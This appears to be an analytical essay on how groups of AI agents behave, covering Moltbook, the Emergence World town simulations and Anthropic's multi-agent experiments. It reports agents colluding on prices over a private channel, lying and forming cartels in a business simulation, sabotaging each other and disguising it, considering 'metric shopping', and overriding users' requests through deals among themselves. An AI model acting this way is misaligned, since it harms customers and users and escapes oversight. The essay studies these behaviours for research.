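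Tice and colleagues (2026) found that increasing the share of early training text that described badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is direct evidence that such text matters, but it doesn't show how much existing science fiction contributes to the posts on Moltbook. Researchers disagree about the effect of writing about AI risk. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay, but not with the idea that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Bowman thinks descriptions of AI behaving badly help cause such behavior, but that developers can do a lot to counter this through their choice of training data.

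Other researchers have found personas in models' internal activity. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Strengthening a pattern produced the trait, and system prompts or examples in the context could strengthen or weaken the pattern. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for being an assistant. Pushing models away from it seemed to make them stop identifying themselves as AIs, and emotional conversations could move them in the same direction. A feed full of confessions might have a similar effect on an agent.

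A model's trained tendencies evidently make some roles harder to prompt than others. Bowman tried to make Claude write the dark prophecies found in some Infinite Backrooms transcripts, using instructions in a similar style. Claude wrote almost none, and the "spiritual bliss" conversations kept appearing instead.

A similar experiment for Moltbook would give copies of one agent the same feed, but remove the site's name and every mention of AI for half of them. Observational studies can't replace this. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that agents' talk of selfhood arises from "narrative coherence and task-oriented functionality". But they had adopted the view of models as "chameleons" that enact personas before analyzing any posts. They also couldn't vary the agents' instructions, so their data are compatible with role play but don't test it.

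### "Peak AI theater"

An MIT Technology Review article headlined "Moltbook was peak AI theater" describes even the posts written by bots as "more puppetry than autonomy", in a passage quoted in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026). Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 cites the magazine's reporting and concludes that everything about Moltbook is hype.

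Calling the agents' posts "theater" could mean that people control everything the agents say, as puppeteers would, or that the agents improvise from a premise people give them. Greyling is right that people set up the accounts and supply the prompts. But an owner who tells an agent to post something, without naming a subject, hasn't explicitly directed what it says. The article's puppetry metaphor fits the token campaigns well, but improvisation better describes many other posts.

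Agents that are improvising can also influence one another, though critics often cite role play to dismiss claims of social influence. According to the New York Times article *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison was amused that the bots "coaxed each other" into sounding like the computers of old science fiction. If so, they were playing parts and affecting each other at the same time, since each agent's post became a cue for the next.

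### Roles that affect actions

Even pure role play can have serious consequences. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money to a real bank account, it is little comfort that the chatbot was only playing a role. Kantrowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, where he considers Moltbook mostly role play but notes that its bots control their own computers. Harlan Stewart thought people had guided some of the posts, but he also told Fortune that agents acting autonomously are "not science fiction".

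Alexander proposes asking whether agents' words have real causes and real effects, and setting aside whether the agents mean them. Suppose an agent posts that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site and complains more when the project is going badly. It has a real effect if it makes the agent more likely to choose an online shop over a cryptocurrency project when later offered both. A religion that bans the use of tools on the Sabbath would have a real effect if the agents that followed it stopped working for their owners one day a week.

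Alexander compares the agents to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that he raises a horde and overthrows the mayor. At that point, it hardly matters whether he is still acting. The same is true of useful work, because an agent that produces a working program has written one even if it was pretending.

Some Moltbook posts fail this test. One agent thanked another for a method that had cured its habit of spending weeks debating software design. Alexander notes that this kind of agent had existed for only a few weeks, so the story was almost certainly made up. One would expect a model imitating a grateful programmer to invent such a story.

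The Assistant, however, seems to be more than a part the model plays for one scene. Fish suggests asking how easily a model can be moved out of a character, and how well the character predicts what the system does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a task Claude prefers and a harmful one, then had the model finish the user's sentence. In one version, the model chose the coin result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the message, whereas the same model before assistant training typically chose the two results about equally often. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the outcome even though the model was writing the user's words.

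Agents can role-play in their actions as well as their words. In a safety test that Bowman describes, Claude found evidence of serious wrongdoing, put it in a file and emailed it to an apparently made-up address for a generic investigative reporter. Bowman sees this as a sign of role play, because a model has learned that this isn't how to reach a journalist. Tool use alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. The evidence is stronger when the agent takes steps that are likely to work and revises them if they fail.

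### What would count against role play?

Role play is a good explanation of what agents write about. It accounts for the uprisings, the complaints about memory, the Reddit manners and the claims to experiences no agent could have had. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model that draws on human characters could easily make this mistake.

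Role play is less helpful in explaining who answers whom. Reddit threads and science fiction are both full of dialogue, so a faithful imitation of either should be too, but few exchanges on Moltbook go both ways. Role play also doesn't explain why *isnad* spread from one household's assistant to thousands of posts when most new terms did not. Training may enable a model to use the word, but the word has to enter the model's context through another agent's post.

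Evidence can count against the claim that the agents are role-playing only if the claim is narrow enough. If everything a model writes is role play, no post could be a counterexample, because there is always some character who might have written it. The claim would apply equally to a call for revolution and a recipe, so we couldn't use it to decide which to worry about. A narrower claim, that Moltbook's setting causes its agents to write as they do, could be shown to be false. If agents with plain character files wrote about consciousness just as often on a site with a neutral name and feed, the setting would not be the main cause, and a disposition from training would be more likely.

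Marks and colleagues say that behavior very unlike that of any person or fictional character would be evidence against their account. This test is hard to apply because almost any strange behavior could be explained as a failed attempt to write a competent character. They suggest this explanation for a model stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and they may be right.

A goal that persisted across different roles would be better evidence. Shanahan and colleagues suggest checking a chatbot's false statements by regenerating the reply many times and by asking the same question in different contexts. Similarly, if an agent writes on Moltbook that it wants a channel its owner can't read, researchers could regenerate the post many times, then give the agent ordinary work in which it had the means to set up such a channel. If the wish appeared in only some versions of the post and never affected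 the agent's work, the agent was probably playing a part. If the agent took effective steps toward a private channel while playing several unrelated characters, with no mention of Moltbook in its context, the forum's setting could not explain its behavior.

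## How much depends on the model and the platform?

A forum's setting is only one influence on what its agents write. Researchers can test how much the model matters by changing it and keeping the setting fixed. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergence World*, where they ran five versions of a simulated town of ten agents for 15 days. Four versions used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The roles, tools and rules were the same in every version.

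### One town, five populations

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal up to ten at a time. The only other way an agent can die is by a vote of the town, so punches aren't fatal.

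The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the program gives every agent tools for stealing, punching, threatening and burning down buildings. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from its published materials and report in *Guardrails Between Agents* that complaints to the town's police station had no effect.

The agents govern themselves by voting on proposals. A proposal passes if 70 percent of all agents support it, including the proposer, so in a town of ten the proposer needs six other votes. A separate system agent then carries out the decision, which may be to amend the constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one. Emergence AI, the company behind the project, describes in *EMERGENCE WORLD* an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

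| Town | Recorded crimes | Alive at the end | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 of 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 of 10 | Moderate, 55–85% in favor | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | None after about 4 days | A few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | None after 7 days | Proposals but no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | 3 of 10 | The most votes, about 55% in favor | 15 |

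Crime had little to do with whether agents survived. The Gemini town kept all its agents despite 683 crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and died because they neglected their energy. Grok's agents seem to have died the same way. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined that town's logs and concluded that the agents died from lack of energy, not from crime. The Grok and Gemini towns had almost the same crime rate, about 46 crimes a day, and Gemini's total is higher mainly because its town lasted nearly four times as long.

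The Claude town's 98 percent approval, which Emergence AI calls a "rubber-stamp dynamic", could mean that its agents rarely disagreed, but the voting rule may also have hidden disagreement. A proposal passed automatically with the sixth vote in its favor, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If supporters tended to vote first, each proposal could have passed before as many as three opponents had voted.

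### What the town records as a crime

A crime in these towns is an entry in a log. An agent's model writes a request to use, for example, the punching tool, and the program carries it out by changing values in a database. Akkil and colleagues count successful punches, thefts and arson, but not failed attempts or threats.

They don't apply this definition consistently, because their count for the mixed town includes at least one threat. That count is 237 crimes, while Emergence AI's own page gives 352. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, which describes the project's data, lists intimidation under public order. This may account for some of the gap, but neither source explains it.

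The count also leaves out lying. The researchers checked agents' statements against the town's financial records and confirmed 18 cases, the most in any town, in which a Claude agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while it still had some. But a plea sent to five neighbors counts as five cases, and the Grok town's four cases in four days were nearly as frequent.

The prompts encouraged some of the crimes. Every agent has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, then adds that violence is criminal. One agent, Anchor, has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations, and another, Blackbox, has instructions to "take what you can". The arson tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which gives a model playing a part a motive for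 using it.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the project's makers think the agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. But the prompts gave the agents personalities from the start, and in the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours and Anchor hit back in the same minute.

The prompts can't be the whole explanation either, because the Claude agents received the same ones and had no recorded crimes. Models evidently respond differently to a suggestion to fight.

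### Did the Claude agents learn to steal?

In the mixed town, Claude ran two of the ten agents, Kade and Lovely. Emergence AI writes that its Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" there, and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift.

The evidence is a single episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, along with the town library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents, committed no other offenses in their combined 8,168 actions.

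In the Claude town, Kade had taken 1,826 actions without an offense. If Kade had the same tendency in both towns, and such an episode occurred at random about once in 4,122 actions (the number Kade took in the mixed town), there would still be a 64 percent chance of seeing none in 1,826 actions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Kade changed.

Kade also faced a provocation that the Claude agents didn't, since nobody in their town burned anything down. Taking revenge on an arsonist is different from adopting the neighbors' norms. Stealing from agents that had done Kade no harm would have been better evidence of drift. Researchers could also add one scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents. If some of them retaliated, it would show that provocation is enough, without a bad example from other models.

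The Grok agents changed more. Offenses made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town but 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority", although they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority" when they discuss Claude. The first description is closer to their data, because two of the ten agents, Flora and Mira, both Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 offenses.

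But Grok also had different roles in the two towns. In the mixed town it ran only the scientist, the capability architect and Blackbox, while in its own town it also ran Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict. A fair test would compare the three characters that Grok ran in both towns.

### What one run can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town "several times" but report figures from only one run of each. They don't say how many runs there were, how much the results varied or how they chose the run they call representative. They report that the general character of each town was consistent across runs, and they caution against using the figures to rank models.

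Hyland-Wood and colleagues show that a single run can mislead, because Grok agents can look violent in one run and peaceful in another. They were testing their own product for enforcing rules between agents, but they also ran their rebuilt town without it, using a newer Grok model. Three runs with identical rules produced 33, 4 and 0 crimes. Five later runs, in which a proven report led to a penalty, produced 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2.

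In the second of their four studies, one character, Anchor, also committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90 percent), so much of what looked like a violent society was one agent following its instructions. The original town may have been different, since in its mixed version Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three offenses. The rebuild was also smaller and ran for only two or three simulated days, and its makers adjusted it until it was about as violent as the original Grok town.

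A run of ten agents is one observation because the agents react to one another. One punch can start a chain of retaliation. If Akkil and colleagues' unreported runs were as consistent as they say, the gap between no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town is very likely due to the models. Smaller differences, such as the one between the Gemini and Grok towns' daily rates, could easily be due to chance.

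The results are also specific to the model versions tested. All four models were chosen for their low cost rather than their ability, and xAI has since retired the version of Grok that was used. Emergence AI has announced a second season with stronger models. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds software for running groups of agents. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes it as an "enterprise AI startup".

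### Ranking, with and without popularity

A platform's design can produce social patterns regardless of which model its agents use. The clearest example is a feed that ranks posts by popularity, which draws more activity to posts that are already busy and could by itself produce Moltbook's few enormous discussions.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested how much of this concentration depends on the feed. They simulated a network of 500 people, each with an age, income, religion and political party drawn from an American election survey, and used GPT-4o-mini to write their responses. At each of 10,000 steps, software picked one user, who might post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. They ran the simulation five times.

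The users separated by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that is zero when users follow as many people outside their group as inside it, and −1 when they follow only their own group. It averaged −0.84, which means about 92 percent of follows stayed within the group. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in follower counts.

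Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. But their basic network had a simple one that showed each user ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from strangers.

In a better test, the researchers replaced the popular posts with the newest ones. The most-followed user then averaged 56 followers instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one user has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Ranking therefore caused much of the inequality, though a good deal remained without it. Separation by party did not fall, so the original conclusion about echo chambers stands.

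It is less clear whether the simulated users behave as people would. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models are black boxes with social biases of their own, and that such simulations are hard to check against real data. Törnberg was also one of the two sociologists who objected that agents in the naming game might be mirroring their training data, and the same objection applies here. An agent playing a Republican may follow other Republicans because its model was trained on many accounts of partisans doing so.

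Two other models produced the same general patterns. The mechanism may be universal, or all three models may have learned the same stereotypes. Giving the users invented parties with no history would help to separate these explanations. This doubt matters less for understanding forums of agents than forums of people, because the simulation shows what language-model agents with political characters do when they can post, repost and follow, whether or not they resemble voters.

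### Other patterns a platform can create

Default communities can make agents appear to share an interest. Every new agent on Moltbook joins the same five submolts, for announcements, general discussion, introductions, stories about owners and things learned that day. A large membership in one of these shows only that the agents registered. The defaults could also help explain the many greetings in the first days and the concentration of posts in m/general. De Marzo and colleagues left these five out when they measured how unequal the communities were.

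If many owners start their agents at about the same time with the same wake-up interval, the agents will keep posting in the same minutes, which can look like a planned campaign. Fixed schedules also slow conversation, though this is unlikely to be the main cause of the shallow threads on Moltbook. If two agents each wake every four hours, at evenly spaced times, and answer each other once per visit, ten messages will take them 18 hours, by which time the post has probably sunk far down the feed. With a thirty-minute interval, the same exchange takes a little over two hours, but threads stayed shallow for months after Moltbook adopted that interval.

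A limit on comments can make agents seem uninterested in one another. Moltbook allows a new agent twenty comments on its first day. An agent that uses them all on other agents' posts can't reply that day to anyone who answers. This could account for some of the missing replies among newcomers, but not among established agents with a higher limit.

Platform limits can affect researchers too. Moltbook's interface returns at most 100 comments per request, so a researcher who makes only one request per post will see no discussion with more than 100 comments. De Marzo and colleagues got past this limit by making repeated requests, but they still analyzed how threads branch only in discussions with fewer than 100 comments, because only those records were certain to be complete. The excluded discussions make up 0.49 percent of posts but contain about 62 percent of comments. The finding that threads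 grow wider without growing deeper therefore describes the typical discussion and may not hold for the largest ones.

Lost memory could explain why agents on Moltbook form few lasting relationships. An agent without notes from earlier sessions can't recognize an agent it has met before, and it may introduce itself again or repeat a post. Lost memory could also explain some of the many posts about forgetting.

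Emergence World shows the effect of the opposite design. Its agents keep a dated record of events, a diary and a list of their relationships, and the program puts much of this into every prompt. Kade's threat to Flora mentioned both fires at its home, two at the library and a total of 27 burned buildings. An agent without notes could not have held that grudge. If feuds turn out to be more common in the town than on Moltbook, the reason may be the memory system rather than the models or their characters.

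Where accounts are easy to register, one owner with a few hundred of them can make a new religion appear to have many followers or a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Since many models follow majorities, independent agents may then join the false majority and stay with it even after the duplicate accounts are gone.

### Many copies of one model

Agents that share a model share its blind spots, as in the song experiment, so a crowd of them can be misleading even if each account has a different owner. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which agents built on the same model made correlated choices, so one poor decision tended to recur across many agents.

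Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much such a crowd is worth. If N agents give answers, and the correlation between any two of them is r, their average is as informative as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent agents. With no correlation, a thousand agents count as a thousand. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as about five. Ten thousand agents would also count as about five, because the result can never exceed 1/r. The figure of 0.2 is only an example, and the real correlation will vary with the model and the question.

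If a thousand agents running on one model post that they fear deletion, that is good evidence that the model tends to write such posts in that setting, though a few dozen posts would be nearly as good. It doesn't mean that a thousand separate minds examined their situation and reached the same conclusion.

Using several models makes the agents more independent, but less than the number of brand names suggests, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Copies of the same model can also diverge if they have different roles and experiences. In the mixed town, Gemini ran both Flora, which committed 114 offenses, and Anchor, which committed three. These differences make the copies less correlated but not independent, since they still respond to their circumstances with the same trained habits.

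## Do agents ever really coordinate?

Copies of one model often do the same thing without any contact, so matching behavior is poor evidence of coordination. Better evidence is behavior that depends on what another agent did. For example, one agent might supply what another asked for, two agents might split a job so that neither repeats the other's half, or an agent might keep an agreement it would gain from breaking. Ideally, the group also achieves something its members wouldn't have achieved separately with the same total effort. Shared slang and long threads of agreement don't meet any of these conditions.

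Coordination is hard to find on Moltbook, where agents seldom answer one another. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments with Claude models, and from the records of agent teams that people set up to do one difficult job.

### Forty-five agents and fifteen projects

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), the same prompt and access to a shared forum, and asked the agents to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents searched alone, each in a section of code that the researchers assigned.

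Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The separate agents had to look in the core directories, but about half of the group's flaws were outside them. Counting only flaws in the core directories, the group found roughly five per million tokens and the separate agents about three. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, and because the separate agents found only 21 flaws, the difference could be due to chance. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also concludes that groups and individual agents find similar numbers once token use is taken into account.

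This comparison is a little unfair to the group, because it apparently counts the tokens the group spent outside the core directories but leaves out what the group found there. The experiment also changed two things at once, since the agents in the group could talk to each other and could choose where to search. Letting 45 agents choose where to search, but without a forum, would show how much the talking contributed.

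The separate agents found 21 flaws, and the group also found 12 of them, so the separate agents added only nine that the group had missed. Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both, but those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found.

The way the group worked is better evidence of coordination than its total. Its agents built tools for themselves and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. They all began with the same model and prompt, so something must have caused them to diverge. They may have read on the forum what the others were already doing and chosen different work, but an agent could also specialize by continuing with whatever worked first.

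### Building a game together

Writing a large program is harder to divide among agents than searching for flaws. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search, but the parts of a program have to fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared store of code. Some groups were told only to form teams. Others received a list of roles, such as programming and play testing, or had one agent act as chief executive and assign work. These differences had little effect, and the games were all bad. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

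The groups did differ in how they combined their work. An agent proposes a change to shared code through a pull request, and the change takes effect only when someone merges it. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running newer models merged most of their pull requests.

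Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written a larger share. An agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that wrote 10 percent of every file it worked on would score 0.9.

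By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, merged most of its changes while sharing files to a noticeable degree.

Working in separate files can be a sign of good planning if the agents first agree on who will write what and how the parts will connect. The low quality of the games suggests that the agents didn't plan well, but Anthropic attributes it to the models' poor taste in games, and a lone agent might have made one just as bad. These results don't show whether working in a group helped or hurt.

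### Acting alike without agreeing

In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at the same time, and 18 of the 30 gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in one run couldn't have copied the title from agents in another, so it must have come from the model.

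Agents that could talk to each other still sometimes made the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group to work together and each make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws pictures by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another. Communication also didn't stop agents from all defecting at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting. The agents had settled on the same strategy, and defecting together lowered their overall scores.

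Similarity did the most harm when agents competed for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Each agent had come up with the same bad idea separately, though an observer who saw only the traffic might have suspected an organized campaign. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though it expects the results to depend on the model and its instructions.

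### Fixing prices

Agents that sell the same product have a reason to coordinate at their customers' expense. In a Bertrand game, sellers set prices and buyers choose the cheapest seller. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in such a market, gave them the same wholesale price, and told each to maximize its own profit.

Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item, agree to charge 16, and split 30 customers equally each round. Each sells ten items and earns 60. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 takes all 30 customers and earns nearly 180. Keeping to the agreement therefore means giving up nearly 120 that round, which a seller will do only if it expects the others to keep to the agreement too, or to retaliate if it doesn't.

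When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is full coordination if they kept to those prices, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often they did.

Even without a direct channel, the agents matched prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Fierce competition would also produce equal prices, though close to the wholesale price, and copies of one model might choose the same number independently. Giving each agent a list of false prices would show whether it was following the others.

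An agent's willingness to fix prices depends on its training, not just on its ability to see the advantage. Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and that the behavior disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8.

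### Whom to believe

Agents can't coordinate well if they believe everything they hear or ignore everything they didn't already know. Anthropic tested both problems.

In the first test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent about the lying, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent.

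The second test used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three facts in Ann's favor. Each also knows one fact in Ben's favor that the others don't. To any one agent, Ann leads by three facts to one, but if the agents pool their facts, Ben leads by four to three. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention their private facts and the others take them seriously.

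Anthropic ran 400 group discussions per model, on hiring, investment and property. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

The single agent's score shows that the groups were losing information, but the right baseline for judging whether discussion helped is the choice each member would make alone, with only its own facts. If members alone would mostly choose the wrong option, as in the example, then the Mythos 5 groups usually reached an answer that their members wouldn't have reached separately. This would be good evidence of coordination, though on a small scale.

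Anthropic points out that making an agent more suspicious would protect it from the lying scout but also make it dismiss the one colleague who knows something important. Yet Mythos 5 did well on both tests. It seems to have been better at judging when to trust, perhaps because checking a report against other evidence helps on both.

### Three agents with incompatible jobs

In each trial of one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None of the agents knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 trials per model.

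Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though the others were following instructions just as they were. The agents protected their own work, sabotaged the work of others, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. The conflict had the structure of a war, since each act of self-defense looked like an attack to the other side. The agents were responding to one another, but they weren't coordinating until they found a compatible aim.

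Anthropic sorted the trials into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the fight was still going when time ran out. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of trials with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

To reach a truce, the agents had to recognize that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They then left messages in the shared files, apologized, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". Removing the sabotage left each agent open to attack if the others broke the truce, so it is better evidence of coordination than the apologies, which carried no risk.

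In several trials, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent writing in Rust thought about which measurements would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". After Rust won, the others gave up their own versions, as they had agreed. Of all the behavior in Anthropic's experiments, this comes closest to agents keeping an agreement that required a real sacrifice.

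Two of the three agents abandoned what their users had asked for because of a deal the agents had made among themselves, in which the users had no say. From a user's point of view, the agents that stopped and asked a person to decide behaved better than the ones that settled the matter by contest.

The agents may also reach truces so often partly because they are identical. Copies will probably agree on which offers are fair, and each may easily guess what the others are thinking. Agents running models from different companies might take longer to agree, or might not agree at all.

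#### Is it just a matter of better models?

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence, and some of the results support this. Sonnet 5 shared code more than the larger Mythos Preview did, and agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so their greater ability first made them more effective opponents. But Mythos 5 avoided the liar, pooled hidden facts and made truces much more reliably than the earlier models, which is at least consistent with coordination depending largely on ability.

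Newer models are also trained differently, so the tests can't separate ability from habits Anthropic trained in. Anderson notes that AI companies now train agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others. This training could make an agent better at dividing work without making it better at anything else.

### A proof by dozens of agents

Some teams of agents have achieved far more than the groups in these experiments. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when the exponent n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In 11 days they wrote about 13 million lines, including some 29,500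 intermediate theorems.

The agents' first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, they made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of work.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain why simply giving agents a shared set of files works badly. A change to one file can force the computer to recheck many others, and agents working in the same file interfere with one another. Prove2Me instead keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. An agent that can't prove a hard theorem directly can submit a sketch, which proves the theorem on the assumption that several smaller statements are true. Each smaller statement becomes a task any agent can take, and proving them all completes the proof of the hard theorem.

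An agent using this system can rely on a statement another agent proved without trusting that agent, because Lean has already checked the proof. But Lean can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics. Agents can also waste days trying to prove a false statement. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.

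#### What the agents did for one another

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes the agents' reasoning and messages. On the tenth day, one agent handed another a problem estimated to take "weeks". The second agent solved it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs contained the hard part. Four minutes later, a third agent's statement that depended on the result was also proved.

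On the last day, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to write a proof, another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Agents' comments also changed what others did next in smaller ways. One agent dropped its planned approach after a colleague pointed out a mistake, and another learned from a reviewer that a statement it expected to be difficult followed in a few lines from two lemmas the team had already proved.

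The published excerpts show agents answering requests and passing work to whichever agent could do it best. Claude chose most of these excerpts, so we can't tell from them how often such exchanges happened or how many warnings the agents ignored, but the finished proof is hard to explain if such cooperation was rare.

The agents coordinated less well on material that many of them needed. In Claude's own assessment of the result, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Prove2Me prevented collisions partly by letting agents work separately, much as Opus 4.8 agents did in the fantasy game, which led to a lot of repetition.

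#### How much people directed it

People wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They sometimes encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as when the researcher Tianyi Peng asked them to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents decided how to divide the proof and who would do each part.

The agents organized an enormous job largely by themselves, but people had chosen the goal, and Peng's group at Columbia University had designed the platform that made the collaboration work. The proof follows a published version of Wiles's argument, so the agents didn't have to discover why the theorem is true. In addition, 106 of the proof's files are adapted from earlier projects led by people.

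Anthropic later repeated the project without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the run. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

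Anthropic gave this team a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so much of the planning was already done. The new model may well have needed less help to coordinate, but testing that would require running the older model with the same materials.

A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours do 28,700 hours of work, which would take one agent more than three years at the same speed. Nobody has tried this with a single agent, so we don't know whether it would eventually finish. The team's demonstrated advantage is speed, which may determine whether a job this size gets done at all.

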